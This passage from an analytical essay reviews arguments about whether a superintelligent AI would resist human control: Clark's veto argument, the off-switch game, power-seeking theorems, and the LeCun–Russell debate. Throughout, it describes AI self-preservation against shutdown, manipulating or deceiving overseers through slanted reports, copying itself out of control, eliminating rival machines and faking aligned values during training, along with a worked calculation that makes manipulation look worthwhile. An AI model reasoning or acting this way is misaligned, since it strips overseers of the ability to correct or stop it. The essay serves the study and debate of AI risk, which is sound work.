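- Removal means taking away people's power to intervene, by force if necessary.
- Compliance means accepting the risk and carrying on.
- Indispensability means becoming so useful that people don't want to switch the machine off.
- Influence means changing people's reasons so that they intervene less often.

Clark compares each response with compliance. The net gain is *qΔ − c − p(d′ − d)*, where *q* is the chance that the response works, *Δ* is how much of the loss it recovers and *c* is what the machine gives up to make the attempt. The last term accounts for the danger of provoking people, where *p* is the chance that they intervene because of the attempt and *d′* is what the machine loses if they do.

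An invented example shows why the quieter responses could be more attractive. Suppose a machine needs ten years to finish a project and faces a 5% chance of being shut down each year. If it complies, it has about a 60% chance of finishing. If it tries removal, with a 50% chance of success, its chance of finishing falls to 50%. An influence campaign with the same chance of success would, if it worked, cut the yearly chance of shutdown to 2% and raise the chance of finishing to 82%. If there is also a 40% chance that the campaign has no effect and a 10% chance that people discover it and shut the machine down, the machine finishes about 65% of the time, which is better than compliance or removal.

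Clark sees the same pattern among people. Employees and companies almost never try to get rid of their bosses or regulators, but they often lobby them, withhold information from them or make themselves hard to replace. Removing people stays unattractive for a machine as long as they can detect an attempt, would respond severely and supply much of what the machine needs. But a machine can weaken all of these protections by gaining influence over people and making itself hard to replace, so it might do that first and try to remove people later. Clark's formula can't rule this out because it compares responses in a single round.

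A machine could also get around the veto by copying itself to computers that people don't control. Clark calls this "bypass" and considers it the more typical worry with machines that value human welfare, because it doesn't require harming anyone and is meant to go unnoticed.

### Why a machine that values welfare might weaken human authority

If a machine's goal truly requires people to flourish, killing them would defeat it. Clark sets a strict test for such goals. A goal of producing smiles fails because the machine might find a way to produce them without people, and a goal of minimizing human suffering fails because a world without people contains none. Even a goal that passes the test protects only people's welfare, not their authority over the machine, unless that authority is part of the goal.

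A machine that runs a country's hospitals might be sure that its plan will save lives, but a regulator could halt the plan because of a lawsuit or an election. To prevent this, the machine could leave the regulator's stop button working and write its reports so that the regulator never sees a reason to press it. Patients may be healthier as a result, but the regulator would no longer have any real control.

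Clark argues that a machine that values welfare could still manipulate the people who hold the veto, even though manipulation harms them, because they are so few. Clark assumes that the leading AI companies and their regulators employ about 20,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people. Suppose the machine adds up everyone's welfare and counts manipulation as a harm only to those it manipulates. Even if manipulation destroyed all the value in the overseers' lives, the total would fall by about 2.5 parts in a million. The machine would accept that loss for almost any worthwhile gain elsewhere.

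This calculation is the most original part of the paper, but, as Clark acknowledges, it holds only under narrow assumptions. It fails if the machine's goal rules out manipulation altogether, or if living under unaccountable power counts as a harm to everyone governed. It can fail if the goal gives extra weight to whoever is worst off. It is much weaker if the machine has to manipulate the general public to change what the overseers do. A machine that expected the overseers to catch its errors would also lose those corrections if it manipulated the overseers.

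Clark admits that few serious theories of welfare fit the assumptions. Clark still sees reason to worry because developers train machines on crude measures of welfare, which could easily leave out people's authority. That is plausible, but Clark presents it as an extrapolation and does not show that any deployed system has such a goal.

People may also stop using their veto for a good reason. If they can see clearly what a machine is doing and decide that it deserves their trust, they keep their authority, since they could still change their minds. But the veto goes unused whether the machine has earned their trust or manipulated them, so an overseer can't tell which has happened just by watching the machine behave well.

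### How far the veto argument reaches

The veto argument applies to machines that try to achieve their goals as fully as possible. A machine that stops once a result is good enough, or plans only a few minutes ahead, may never take shutdown into account. Clark also shows that the veto would hinder a machine in pursuing its goals, but doesn't estimate by how much. Hardware failures and competing machines would hinder it in similar ways, and the veto might barely hinder a well-behaved machine that people rarely want to stop.

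The philosopher Dmitri Gallow raises a more basic doubt about whether machines would tend to preserve themselves. He finds that an agent with randomly chosen desires would have some bias toward keeping those desires and keeping its options open, but he finds no reason to think it more likely than not to promote its own survival. Clark replies that the veto argument assumes a goal the machine must keep running to achieve, which shutdown would set back, and makes no claim about random desires. This is a fair answer, but it leaves open how many machines would have such goals, a question that theorems about most goals are meant to address.

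The biggest uncertainty is whether advanced machines will be settled. Clark conjectures that they will be by default, because current training methods don't build in any doubt about the goal. But Clark concedes that present evidence is against this, since models' tendency to guard their goals seems to depend more on how developers train them than on how capable they are. Paul Christiano has argued the opposite, that training could make a machine's willingness to accept correction self-reinforcing.

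Clark also tested whether AI systems could work out the argument themselves. He gave eight models from different developers the premises in neutral language and asked what followed. In a pilot, none met all the criteria, mainly because one criterion required answers to state that the reasoning did not depend on the content of the goal. Three models also did not conclude that the machine had a reason to reduce the risk of intervention, because the premises put the veto outside its control. After Clark clarified the premise about the veto and changed the scoring, six of the eight reached the full conclusion in most of their answers.

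The result shows that current models can follow the argument when given its premises, but it is not evidence that they would act on it. The premises also included the most disputed assumption, that the machine sees no value in correction.

### The off-switch game

A machine that does see value in correction can have a positive reason to keep its off switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, proved this with a simple model of a robot and a human. The robot wants whatever is good for the human but isn't sure what that is. It has a plan that is worth *U* to her, where *U* may be positive or negative, and it has three options:

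- It can act at once, which is worth *E[U]*, the average value of the plan given what the robot believes.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer by showing her the plan and letting her decide whether to switch it off.

A rational human who knows what she wants allows the plan when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so deferring to her is worth *E[max(U, 0)]*. Because max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, deferring is never worse than the other options. If the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad, deferring is strictly better.

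Suppose the robot believes there is an 80% chance that its plan is worth +10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Deferring to the human is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because she blocks the plan whenever it is bad. The robot therefore gains 4 points by letting her keep control of the switch.

Real people make mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, deferring is worth 8(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 8 − 12*e*. That is more than 4 when *e* is under one third. The robot can therefore gain from deferring to a fairly unreliable supervisor if it is unsure enough about its own plan.

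The advantage shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident that the plan is good. The table keeps the same payoffs and varies only that confidence.

| Robot's confidence in the plan | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a human who never errs | Deferring wins if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never wins |

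A robot that is 100% certain its plan is good has no reason to defer. It expects the human either to approve the plan or to block it by mistake, so it has nothing to learn from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler doesn't, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

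Their own model of human error is more realistic than a fixed rate, because the human errs mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the advantage of deferring is

σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here *π* is the probability that she lets the plan go ahead, *π′* is how fast that probability rises as the plan gets better, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very unsure and her choices closely follow the plan's true value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch were triggered at random, for example by lightning. A robot has no reason to preserve a switch that is triggered at random. It defers to a person because her decision gives it information about *U*.

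Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as unsure as possible about what people want, since it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot could learn this some other way, it might disable the switch, find out what she wants and then decide for itself.

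Later researchers have revised the game's mathematics. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the interaction as a game of incomplete information, in which the human knows the plan's value and the robot has only a probability distribution over that value. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) calls that setting artificial and uses a signaling game instead, in which one player's move can reveal information to the other. It repeats the warning that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain about what people want and knows they are irrational.

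The off-switch game gives designers something to aim for, but it doesn't refute the habitat argument. Its robot has no goal except the human's good, while the habitat argument is about a machine whose goals give human welfare little or no weight. A paperclip maker could be very unsure how many paperclips people want and still not defer to them, because it isn't trying to give them what they want. Clark makes the related point that a machine may fully understand that people gave it its goal without taking this as a reason to doubt the goal.

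Even a robot that fits the model may have less reason to defer to people as it improves. It becomes more certain of what people want as it learns more about them, and their mistakes look larger by comparison as it becomes more capable. Both changes move the robot toward the bottom of the table. The reason to defer may therefore be weakest in a superintelligence, even though that is the machine people would most want to defer to them.

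### Machines with incomplete preferences

All these calculations assume that the machine can rank any two futures, including one in which people shut it down early and one in which they don't. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed building machines that can't rank such a pair.

Such a machine might prefer making ten paperclips to making five if shutdown comes after one year either way. But it would have no preference between making ten paperclips before a shutdown in year one and making a thousand before a shutdown in year ten, even if someone added an extra paperclip to either side. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent machine would choose whichever side had the extra paperclip. Since the machine doesn't favor later shutdown over earlier shutdown, the design aims to leave it with no reason to spend resources on delaying shutdown.

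Thornley has also proved theorems on the other side of the question. Under fairly mild conditions, agents with ordinary preferences will often try to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed, or cause it to be pressed, even if they must give up something they value. The more patient they are, the more they will give up, which fits the fifty-year column of the shutdown table.

Clark accepts that the veto argument doesn't cover machines with incomplete preferences, because it requires a single scale for comparing futures. Thornley's design also doesn't require the machine to doubt its goal, so it could cover machines that the off-switch game does not. The practical difficulty is that developers would have to train these preferences into a very capable machine and make sure they lasted.

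An older idea was to make machines indifferent to being shut down. Nate Soares and colleagues, who designed the proposal, found a serious flaw in it. An indifferent machine would make no effort, however small, to ensure that the machines it built could also be shut down.

### The threat of a rival machine

People could threaten a superintelligence even if they could not switch it off. MIRI points out that people could build a second one with different goals. MIRI expects that the first machine would probably eliminate all its rivals for good if it had an easy way to do so.

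People seem to pose little threat to a machine strong enough to defeat them, but the possibility of a rival machine helps the threat branch with this difficulty. Even if the first machine had copies all over the world and no working off switch, people who had already built one superintelligence might be able to build another. Incomplete preferences of Thornley's kind wouldn't necessarily stop the machine from treating this as a threat, because a rival could take its resources without shutting it down, and it would still prefer to make more paperclips in the same number of years.

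The threat people pose to a machine matters more the further ahead it plans. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that people build a rival able to defeat it. The machine has an 82% chance of avoiding this for ten years, but only a 13% chance of avoiding it for a century. Machines with very long-term goals are therefore the most dangerous to people. The 2% might be far too high if the first machine had a large lead, since it would keep improving while people worked on the rival.

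A machine would not need to kill anyone to stop people from building a rival. Advanced AI depends on chip factories and large data centers, which are few and hard to hide, so a machine that controlled them could block new projects and leave people alone in most other ways. People would still permanently lose a major choice about their future, and the machine might need a lot of surveillance to enforce the ban. Killing people would not remove rival machines that already existed, and, as Clark notes, the machine could lose an ally against those rivals.

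## The reply that capability does not entail hostile goals

Both branches of the habitat argument need premise 1, that the superintelligence has far-reaching goals in which human welfare counts for little or nothing. Critics answer that a machine's great capability is no reason to believe this. Some say the urge to dominate comes from evolution, which machines never went through. Others say intelligence and goals are independent, so a machine's intelligence reveals nothing about its goals. Still others say systems trained on human writing absorb human values along with human knowledge. A critic can't hold all three views without qualification, because the claim about absorbed values denies that intelligence and goals are independent.

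### Horns, elephants and the urge to dominate

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made the argument from evolution in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They compared intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but don't make it want to fight. In their view, people link intelligence with dominance because clever primates used it to rise within their groups. If humans had evolved from elephants or orangutans, the link would seem much less natural. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without clear hierarchies, and orangutans live largely alone. Males of both species do fight, mainly over mates, which suggested to LeCun and Zador that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. AI systems never had to survive natural selection, so they had no need to develop a survival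 instinct.

In *Apocalypse A.I.*, Shermer quotes a similar complaint by the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2015 that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence."

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives the most detailed biological version of this reply. Unlike a ball, which goes wherever someone pushes it, a thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water. Living things pursue goals like this because they die if they stop maintaining themselves, and natural selection removed those that didn't try hard enough. Selection also made them compete for resources, which gave rise to the appetite for power. A data center needs electricity too, but its staff take care of that, and Heylighen expects that an AI whose power failed would simply stop. Users and companies keep the AI systems they find useful, so selection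 favors systems that please people, to the point of flattery.

This reply is a good answer to anyone who expects a machine like HAL to seek power because it is clever. It is weaker as a prediction about trained machines, because training is also a kind of selection. Heylighen describes reinforcement learning, in which a system repeats whatever earned it a reward, as a more efficient form of the trial and error behind evolution. If training rewards systems for finishing difficult tasks, it could favor any habit that helps them do so, including getting around people who interfere.

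AI systems might also begin to evolve by copying themselves with variations and competing. The argument from evolution would then support the view that they are dangerous. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) cites the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who warn that evolvable AI might be dangerous long before it reaches human-level intelligence.

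Shermer adds an argument about probability, quoting the engineer Alan Winfield, who in 2014 listed five things that would all have to happen for AI to become a danger. People would have to build an AI equal to a human, the AI would have to understand fully how it works, make itself superintelligent and start consuming resources, and people would have to fail to shut it down. Winfield called the risk improbable, but the number of steps proves little without an estimate of how likely each one is. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 3%. If each has a 90% chance, it is about 59%.

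### What follows if intelligence and goals are independent

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and it usually appears in arguments for worrying about AI. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, illustrates it with a brilliant machine whose only goal is to dance the Macarena or to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. The thesis is plausible because skill at planning is skill at finding means, and the same skill can serve opposite ends. For example, a programmer can make a strong chess program as good at losing as it was at winning by reversing the sign of the scores it gives to positions.

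LeCun and Zador accept much the same idea and find it reassuring. They write that intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it." If they are right, we can't infer from a superintelligence's capability that it would be hostile or that it would be kind. Its goal could be to cure malaria without hurting anyone, or only to calculate the digits of pi.

Suppose that one AI system in twenty has goals that would lead it to harm people if it could. If goals are independent of capability, one superintelligence in twenty has such goals too. Greater capability has not made these goals more common, but it has made them far more dangerous, because a superintelligence might take over a country, while a weak system with the same goals may only damage some files.

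The orthogonality thesis doesn't establish even this much independence, since it concerns only what is possible. Some writers go further and treat a future machine's goals as a random draw from all possible goals, which would make human-friendly ones very rare. Gallow grants this for the sake of argument but thinks it is reasonable to doubt. A machine trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing.

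Defenders of the habitat argument claim that great capability will make a machine deadly if it has long-range goals, gives people little weight in them, pursues them consistently and gains more by overriding people than by leaving them alone. They don't need to claim that capable machines are hostile. Capability directly supports only premise 7, that the machine can get its way. The other conditions need separate evidence about how developers build and train AI. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise deny that every capable AI must seek power or resist people who intervene.

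### Values learned from human writing

Heylighen denies that intelligence and values are independent in large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Most authors write what their readers will find acceptable, so acceptable continuations are usually the likely ones. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost always choose a word like "wrong" or "evil".

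Heylighen applies this to Bostrom's paperclip maker. If someone asks a language model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it will draw on knowledge of machinery and materials. Heylighen says there is zero chance that it will propose human flesh as a raw material. The model chooses steps that seem sensible in context, and many human values, some of them inconsistent, shape what seems sensible. It has no master goal that can override all the others.

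He also argues that a machine with such a master goal could not be very intelligent. A chess game with 60 turns and 30 moves to choose from at each turn can go 30⁶⁰ ways, about 4 × 10⁸⁸, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. A machine that judged every possibility by its effect on paperclips would never finish. This is a version of the frame problem in philosophy. People avoid it because their values direct their attention to what matters, and language models avoid it by learning from people.

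The chess example weakens this argument. Chess programs have a single goal and can't examine 10⁸⁸ sequences either, yet they beat every human player by concentrating on promising moves. A paperclip maker could presumably take similar shortcuts. It could still be dangerous even though the frame problem rules out a perfect maximizer.

The claim about absorbed values is more convincing, though Heylighen overstates it. He thinks human texts are very unlikely to contain plans for murder or for overthrowing a government. But he also observes that history is full of wars, coups and poisonings, and people have written about these at length. After training models on human texts, developers reward them for getting results, which can favor steps that few of the writers would have approved. Learning from human writing did not stop OpenAI agents from breaking into Hugging Face's systems in 2026.

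Heylighen concedes that an AI might try to save a user's job by finding material to blackmail the user's boss. He expects that guardrails, which train a model to refuse such actions, will prevent obvious cases like this. But the example has the same structure as the habitat argument, because the AI would harm the boss only as a means to the user's goal.

### LeCun, Russell and the coffee robot

When LeCun shared his essay on Facebook, Stuart Russell and several other researchers challenged it. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange. Russell again used the example of a coffee-fetching robot, but this time the robot had a button that switched off the human who might switch it off.

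If the human would switch the robot off with probability *p*, the robot succeeds with probability 1 − *p* when it leaves the button alone and with probability 1 when it presses the button. Pressing is therefore best whenever *p* is above zero. The robot needs no hatred, survival instinct or desire for power to make this choice. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation."

LeCun answered that only very foolish engineers would build such a robot without safeguards. A simple calculation partly supports him. Suppose the coffee is worth 1, the human uses the switch with probability *p*, and the designers subtract a penalty *c* for harming her. Pressing the button is then worth 1 − *c* and not pressing it is worth 1 − *p*, so the robot does better by pressing only if *c* is smaller than *p*. A penalty of 1 is enough to protect the human however likely she is to use the switch. Zador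 made a related point about retaliation, which would also lower the value of pressing the button.

LeCun also argued that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee. If it misbehaves, people can add new terms to its objective, much as they use education and laws to shape one another. Even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack, he said, just as a person can be killed by a virus. He also claimed that a second machine built only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing power, because specialized machines always beat general ones.

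Russell replied that people give machines badly chosen objectives all the time. His example was Facebook, which used to maximize clicks. LeCun said that the company had stopped doing so several years earlier, and he took this as evidence that people notice mistakes and fix them. Russell's point was that capable engineers had already given a very powerful system the wrong objective. Both readings are fair. Facebook could change course because its software could not resist. A machine that could foresee the correction might have a reason to prevent it, and the off-switch game and Clark's veto argument both examine that situation.

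Zador thought that killing everyone would almost never be a robot's best plan. A weak robot would risk retaliation, and an all-powerful one could instead put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that we should also avoid a robot nobody can switch off. Zador's argument makes extinction look less likely, but disempowerment remains a serious possibility.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the discussion, thought the main question was whether people can fix machines whose values don't match their own. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not.

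Russell's robot has no evolved drives and still has a reason to harm someone, so the argument from evolution fails as a general reassurance. The example is much weaker against the point about independence, because the robot's dangerous goal exists only because Russell gave it one. It has force against the claim that trained systems absorb human values, but only if those values have gaps or the system gives them too little weight relative to its task. LeCun's strongest point at the time was that essentially no AI system was autonomous. That is no longer true, since AI agents now carry out long tasks by themselves.

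### The theorem about optimal policies

In his *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, the AI researcher Alexander Turner wrote that the whole debate should have been about how probable it is that seeking power is a machine's best strategy, or that training will teach it to seek power, given what people believe about its likely objectives.

Turner and colleagues proved a theorem in 2021 that bears on the first half of that question. To illustrate the idea, suppose a machine can end up in any of four states and will then stay there forever. In one state it is shut down, and it can reach the other three only by staying on. Its reward depends only on where it ends up, and the four states get the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in random order. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so staying on is best three quarters of the time. If staying on led to 99 possible end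 states instead of three, it would be best 99% of the time.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out the general version. An agent's power in a state *s* measures how much reward it can expect to collect from there:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to the future, V\*(*s*) is the most total reward it could collect starting from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. If each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw. The state where the machine can still choose among A, B and C has a power of 0.75, the average of the best of three draws.

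According to the theorem, for most reward functions, a state that offers more options has at least as much power as one that offers fewer. A companion theorem gives conditions under which the action that keeps more options open also tends to be the best one. Each plan the agent could follow from a state produces a pattern of visits to future states. Formally, one state offers more options than another if its patterns include all of the other's after a relabeling of states.

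The theorem uses "most" in an unusual sense. If the rewards in any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions will favor the state with more options as will favor the other. The same holds for any mixture of finitely many reward functions, so the theorem doesn't depend on one particular way of choosing the rewards.

But developers choose which outcomes to reward. If they consistently reward a machine for shutting down when an operator asks, they are aiming for the 6 arrangements in which shutdown has the highest reward, and the other 18 matter only if training fails to achieve that aim. The theorem doesn't model training, so it can't show how often training fails. It also describes optimal behavior, which real systems only approximate.

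Researchers later tried to account for training in their theorems. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramár assumed that a trained agent ends up with one of the many goals that fit the rewards it received, and showed that it would then probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their setup is closer to what developers do, but the result still depends on an assumption about which of those goals training tends to produce.

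Neither of the 2021 theorems shows that the machine would harm people. Turner and colleagues conjectured that it would, extrapolating from their results to agents that care about the distant future. They expected the best strategies for such agents to involve accumulating resources at everyone else's expense.

### Gallow's random desires

Gallow approaches the same question through decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are chosen at random, with no outcome more likely than any other to please her. If she has two options, she is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are. With *n* options, her chance of choosing any particular one is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ in the kind of decision Gallow thinks real agents face. This minimum is 25% for three options and about one in a million for 21.

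These results are not very comforting in themselves, because an agent with random desires has no bias for or against people. Gallow wants to find out whether rationality alone would push Sia toward the things on Bostrom's list: survival, keeping the same goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

Three biases do survive his analysis:

- Sia tends to leave less to chance. An option with a certain result may turn out very good or very bad by her lights, while an option with many possible results averages out toward the middle. If an option has results with probabilities *p₁*, *p₂* and so on, the spread in how much she might value it is proportional to √(*p₁*² + *p₂*² + …). An option with four equally likely results has half the spread of a certain one. If she chooses among two certain options and one of these four-way gambles, and her desires follow a bell curve, she picks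 each certain option about 36% of the time and the gamble about 28%.
- Sia tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can choose between *a* and *b* with her present desires, or adopt new ones that will make her choose *a*. Changing gives her one possible outcome, and staying the same lets her pick the better of two. If she values all three outcomes independently, she keeps her desires two times in three.
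- Sia tends to choose options that allow more choices later. If she can take today's prize or wait for any of nine others, today's prize is her favorite only one time in ten, so she usually waits.

Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, better technology, better thinking or more resources. A machine that improved its own mind might even leave more to chance, since it can't know beforehand what it would choose afterward.

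Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to explain how Sia can favor having more choices without having a general bias toward staying alive. Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or pull the trigger, which carries a one-in-six risk of death but lets her choose again if she survives. So a bias toward more choices favors pulling the trigger. In the four-state example, the same bias favors survival, because shutdown allows no further choices and every other state requires staying on. Turner's and Gallow's results are therefore compatible. Which kind of decision a real superintelligence would face remains an open question.

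The same uncertainty applies to people. Sia might remove them because they could change her desires. But other agents also force decisions on her, so a future with people in it might offer her more choices. Even a bias toward harm may be slight. Gallow notes that someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is still unlikely to say either.

Other philosophers have challenged different parts of the thesis. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. This need not contradict Gallow, who finds only a tendency. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the thesis depends on what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. He examines accounts based on probability and on fit,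 and concludes that neither supports the dangerous form of convergence.

### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad's main complaint is that defenders of the thesis slide from a weak claim to a very strong one. The weak claim is that power would help with many goals, and a stronger one is that many intelligent agents would pursue it. To predict disaster, defenders need the strongest claim, that many agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

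This objection identifies a gap in the argument. Defenders would reply that Thorstad refrains because he has human values, which a machine might lack. But that reply relies on premise 1, so they can't also cite the usefulness of power as a reason to believe premise 1.

Thorstad raises three objections to using the 2021 theorem to fill the gap. The first is that the theorem is mainly about avoiding shutdown. A machine that was already trying to disempower humanity would be harder to stop if it resisted shutdown, but that resistance doesn't explain why it would try. "Power" in the theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and a machine that wants to save whales can seek that kind of power without hurting anyone.

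In his second objection, he replaces the single shutdown state with a large network called Dreamland, which the machine can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. In the four-state example, replacing shutdown with 12 dream states would leave 15 end states, and the machine's favorite would be in Dreamland 80% of the time. If the counting is sound, developers could make machines safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if a sensible machine would see that all the dreams are much the same, counting states is not a good guide to what it would do. The objection works well against crude counting. Defenders can still reply that the outcomes open to a running machine differ in ways it would care about, but to support that they need to know something about its goals.

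Thorstad also argues that shuffling an agent's values shows little about how it will behave. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options greatly increases the number of shuffles that favor crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. He thinks a superintelligence with even an imperfect ability to learn morality would also be unlikely to end up with bad values.

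He supports this with a small test. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a language model can recognize what people would object to, but the test is weak evidence of what a machine would do, because a system can describe a moral rule correctly and still break it when it has a task to finish and the means to cheat.

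### The gaps that AI Impacts lists

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, published by the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2022) checks the whole argument for missing steps. Grace concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern but sees no good reason to think disaster is overwhelmingly likely.

Several of the gaps concern goals. A system can be goal-directed without being a maximizer that seizes every opportunity. Grace imagines a house-tidying robot that runs on a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north when in the hallway. It would reliably tidy the house but never look for strange new ways to do so. Customers might prefer such machines, because maximizers are more likely to surprise their owners. The reply is that companies also want AI that can work out a strategy by itself, and that some systems may make themselves more consistent over time. Grace accepts that these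 pressures exist but points out that nobody has measured whether they are strong enough to cause a disaster.

The values an AI learns may also be close enough to human ones. People's values differ, and most people can live with that. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out one part, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace answers that a face without a nose also looks wrong, but AI systems that learn from photographs rarely leave out the nose. People make that kind of mistake when they write a list from memory. The best reply, which Grace acknowledges, is that a system might understand that it is in training and pretend to have the intended values. Its behavior would then look right, but its real goals could be almost anything.

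A machine with short-term goals has little reason to take over the world, just as someone trying to win a timed chess game shouldn't stop to earn money for better lessons. People rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so developers may have little reason to build machines that do. But they could still train a machine to have long-term goals, either deliberately or by accident.

Most of Grace's other gaps concern whether a capable machine could or would overpower people.

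| Gap in the argument | Reply |
|---|---|
| Human power comes mostly from shared knowledge and cooperation. A genius alone in the Stone Age achieved very little. | AI systems can read what people have written, and they may cooperate better than people do. |
| People will have powerful AI tools of their own, which narrows the gap between them and an independent machine. | An independent machine may still be better in fast-moving situations, and some abilities may not exist as tools. |
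| People may not hire machines they can't trust. | A large enough advantage could make the risk seem worth taking. |
| Some tasks leave little room to improve on people, such as tic-tac-toe or long-range weather forecasting. | In a contest, a small advantage can be enough to win. |
| Intelligence often loses to money, allies and legal rights. Elephants don't rule gnats. | Differences among people may be too small to show what a superintelligence could do, though Grace doubts this because chess players vary so widely. |
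| Taking over the world is a very expensive way to achieve most goals, such as finding romance. | It might be much cheaper for a superintelligence, but nobody knows how much cheaper. |
| AI may at first do only a tiny share of the world's thinking. | That share could grow quickly, although people would gain experience along the way. |
| AI that improves AI may still progress slowly, because feedback loops run at very different speeds. | Slow progress gives people time but doesn't change what a machine wants. |
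| Words such as "control" and "power" are vague. | Grace guesses that clearer definitions would leave the argument intact. |

Grace's last objection is that the argument would also apply to corporations. They pursue goals, can do far more than any individual and don't share all of humanity's values, but few people expect them to end the world. Russell had used the same example for the opposite purpose, arguing that fossil-fuel companies had outwitted the rest of humanity over climate change. An obvious reply is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, leave or talk to the police. Grace accepts that this may be the relevant difference, but says the argument about AI must then state it as a premise. That premise is plausible only for a machine that no longer needs human workers.

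## The view that machines and people could share the world

A machine that cares nothing for people has no reason to go out of its way to hurt them. The habitat argument's answer to this is premise 8, that overriding people would be easier for the machine than trading with them, working around them or settling somewhere else. People who expect machines and humans to share the world reject that premise. They can accept that the machine's goals are alien, and some accept that it would win any fight.

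### Different habitats

The software developer Željko Švedic compares what people and computers need. People need oxygen, fresh water, food and mild temperatures, which are found together only in a thin layer at Earth's surface. Computers need electricity, spare parts and a way to get rid of heat. Air and water corrode them, so a dry, airless place may suit them better than the places where people live. If so, people and machines have little to fight over.

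Landry and Ellen start from the same difference in ideal habitats and conclude that machines would remake the Earth to suit themselves. The difference alone doesn't prove this, because machines and people can have different ideal habitats and still need the same things in the same place, as they do now. Data centers stand near power lines, cables and technicians, and solar farms and wheat both do well on flat, sunny land.

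Animals whose interests conflict often settle into arrangements that destroy neither side. Some benefit each other, which biologists call mutualism. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves could easily eat the young but leave them alone, apparently because they find rodents more easily near the monkeys. Other species avoid conflict because fighting would harm them more than staying away, as when swimmers leave a beach full of jellyfish. Most pairs of species are indifferent to each other, as most people are to plankton. A superintelligence could treat people in any of these ways.

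A more capable machine would find it easier to avoid people as well as to conquer them. If a machine needs 10 units of effort to drive people off a copper deposit and 6 to mine a different deposit, it would mine the different one. A machine twice as efficient would need 5 and 3 units, so it would make the same choice.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks power always leads to conquest, but as the machine became more capable, the effort of driving people off would probably fall faster than the effort of mining elsewhere. Driving people off is hard mainly because they resist, and that difficulty could shrink almost to nothing, while mining elsewhere would still involve moving a lot of rock. The many peaceful cases in nature are also weaker evidence than they seem. People leave plankton alone partly because they have little use for the water it lives in, and they have done far more damage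 to animals whose land they wanted to farm.

### Machines in space

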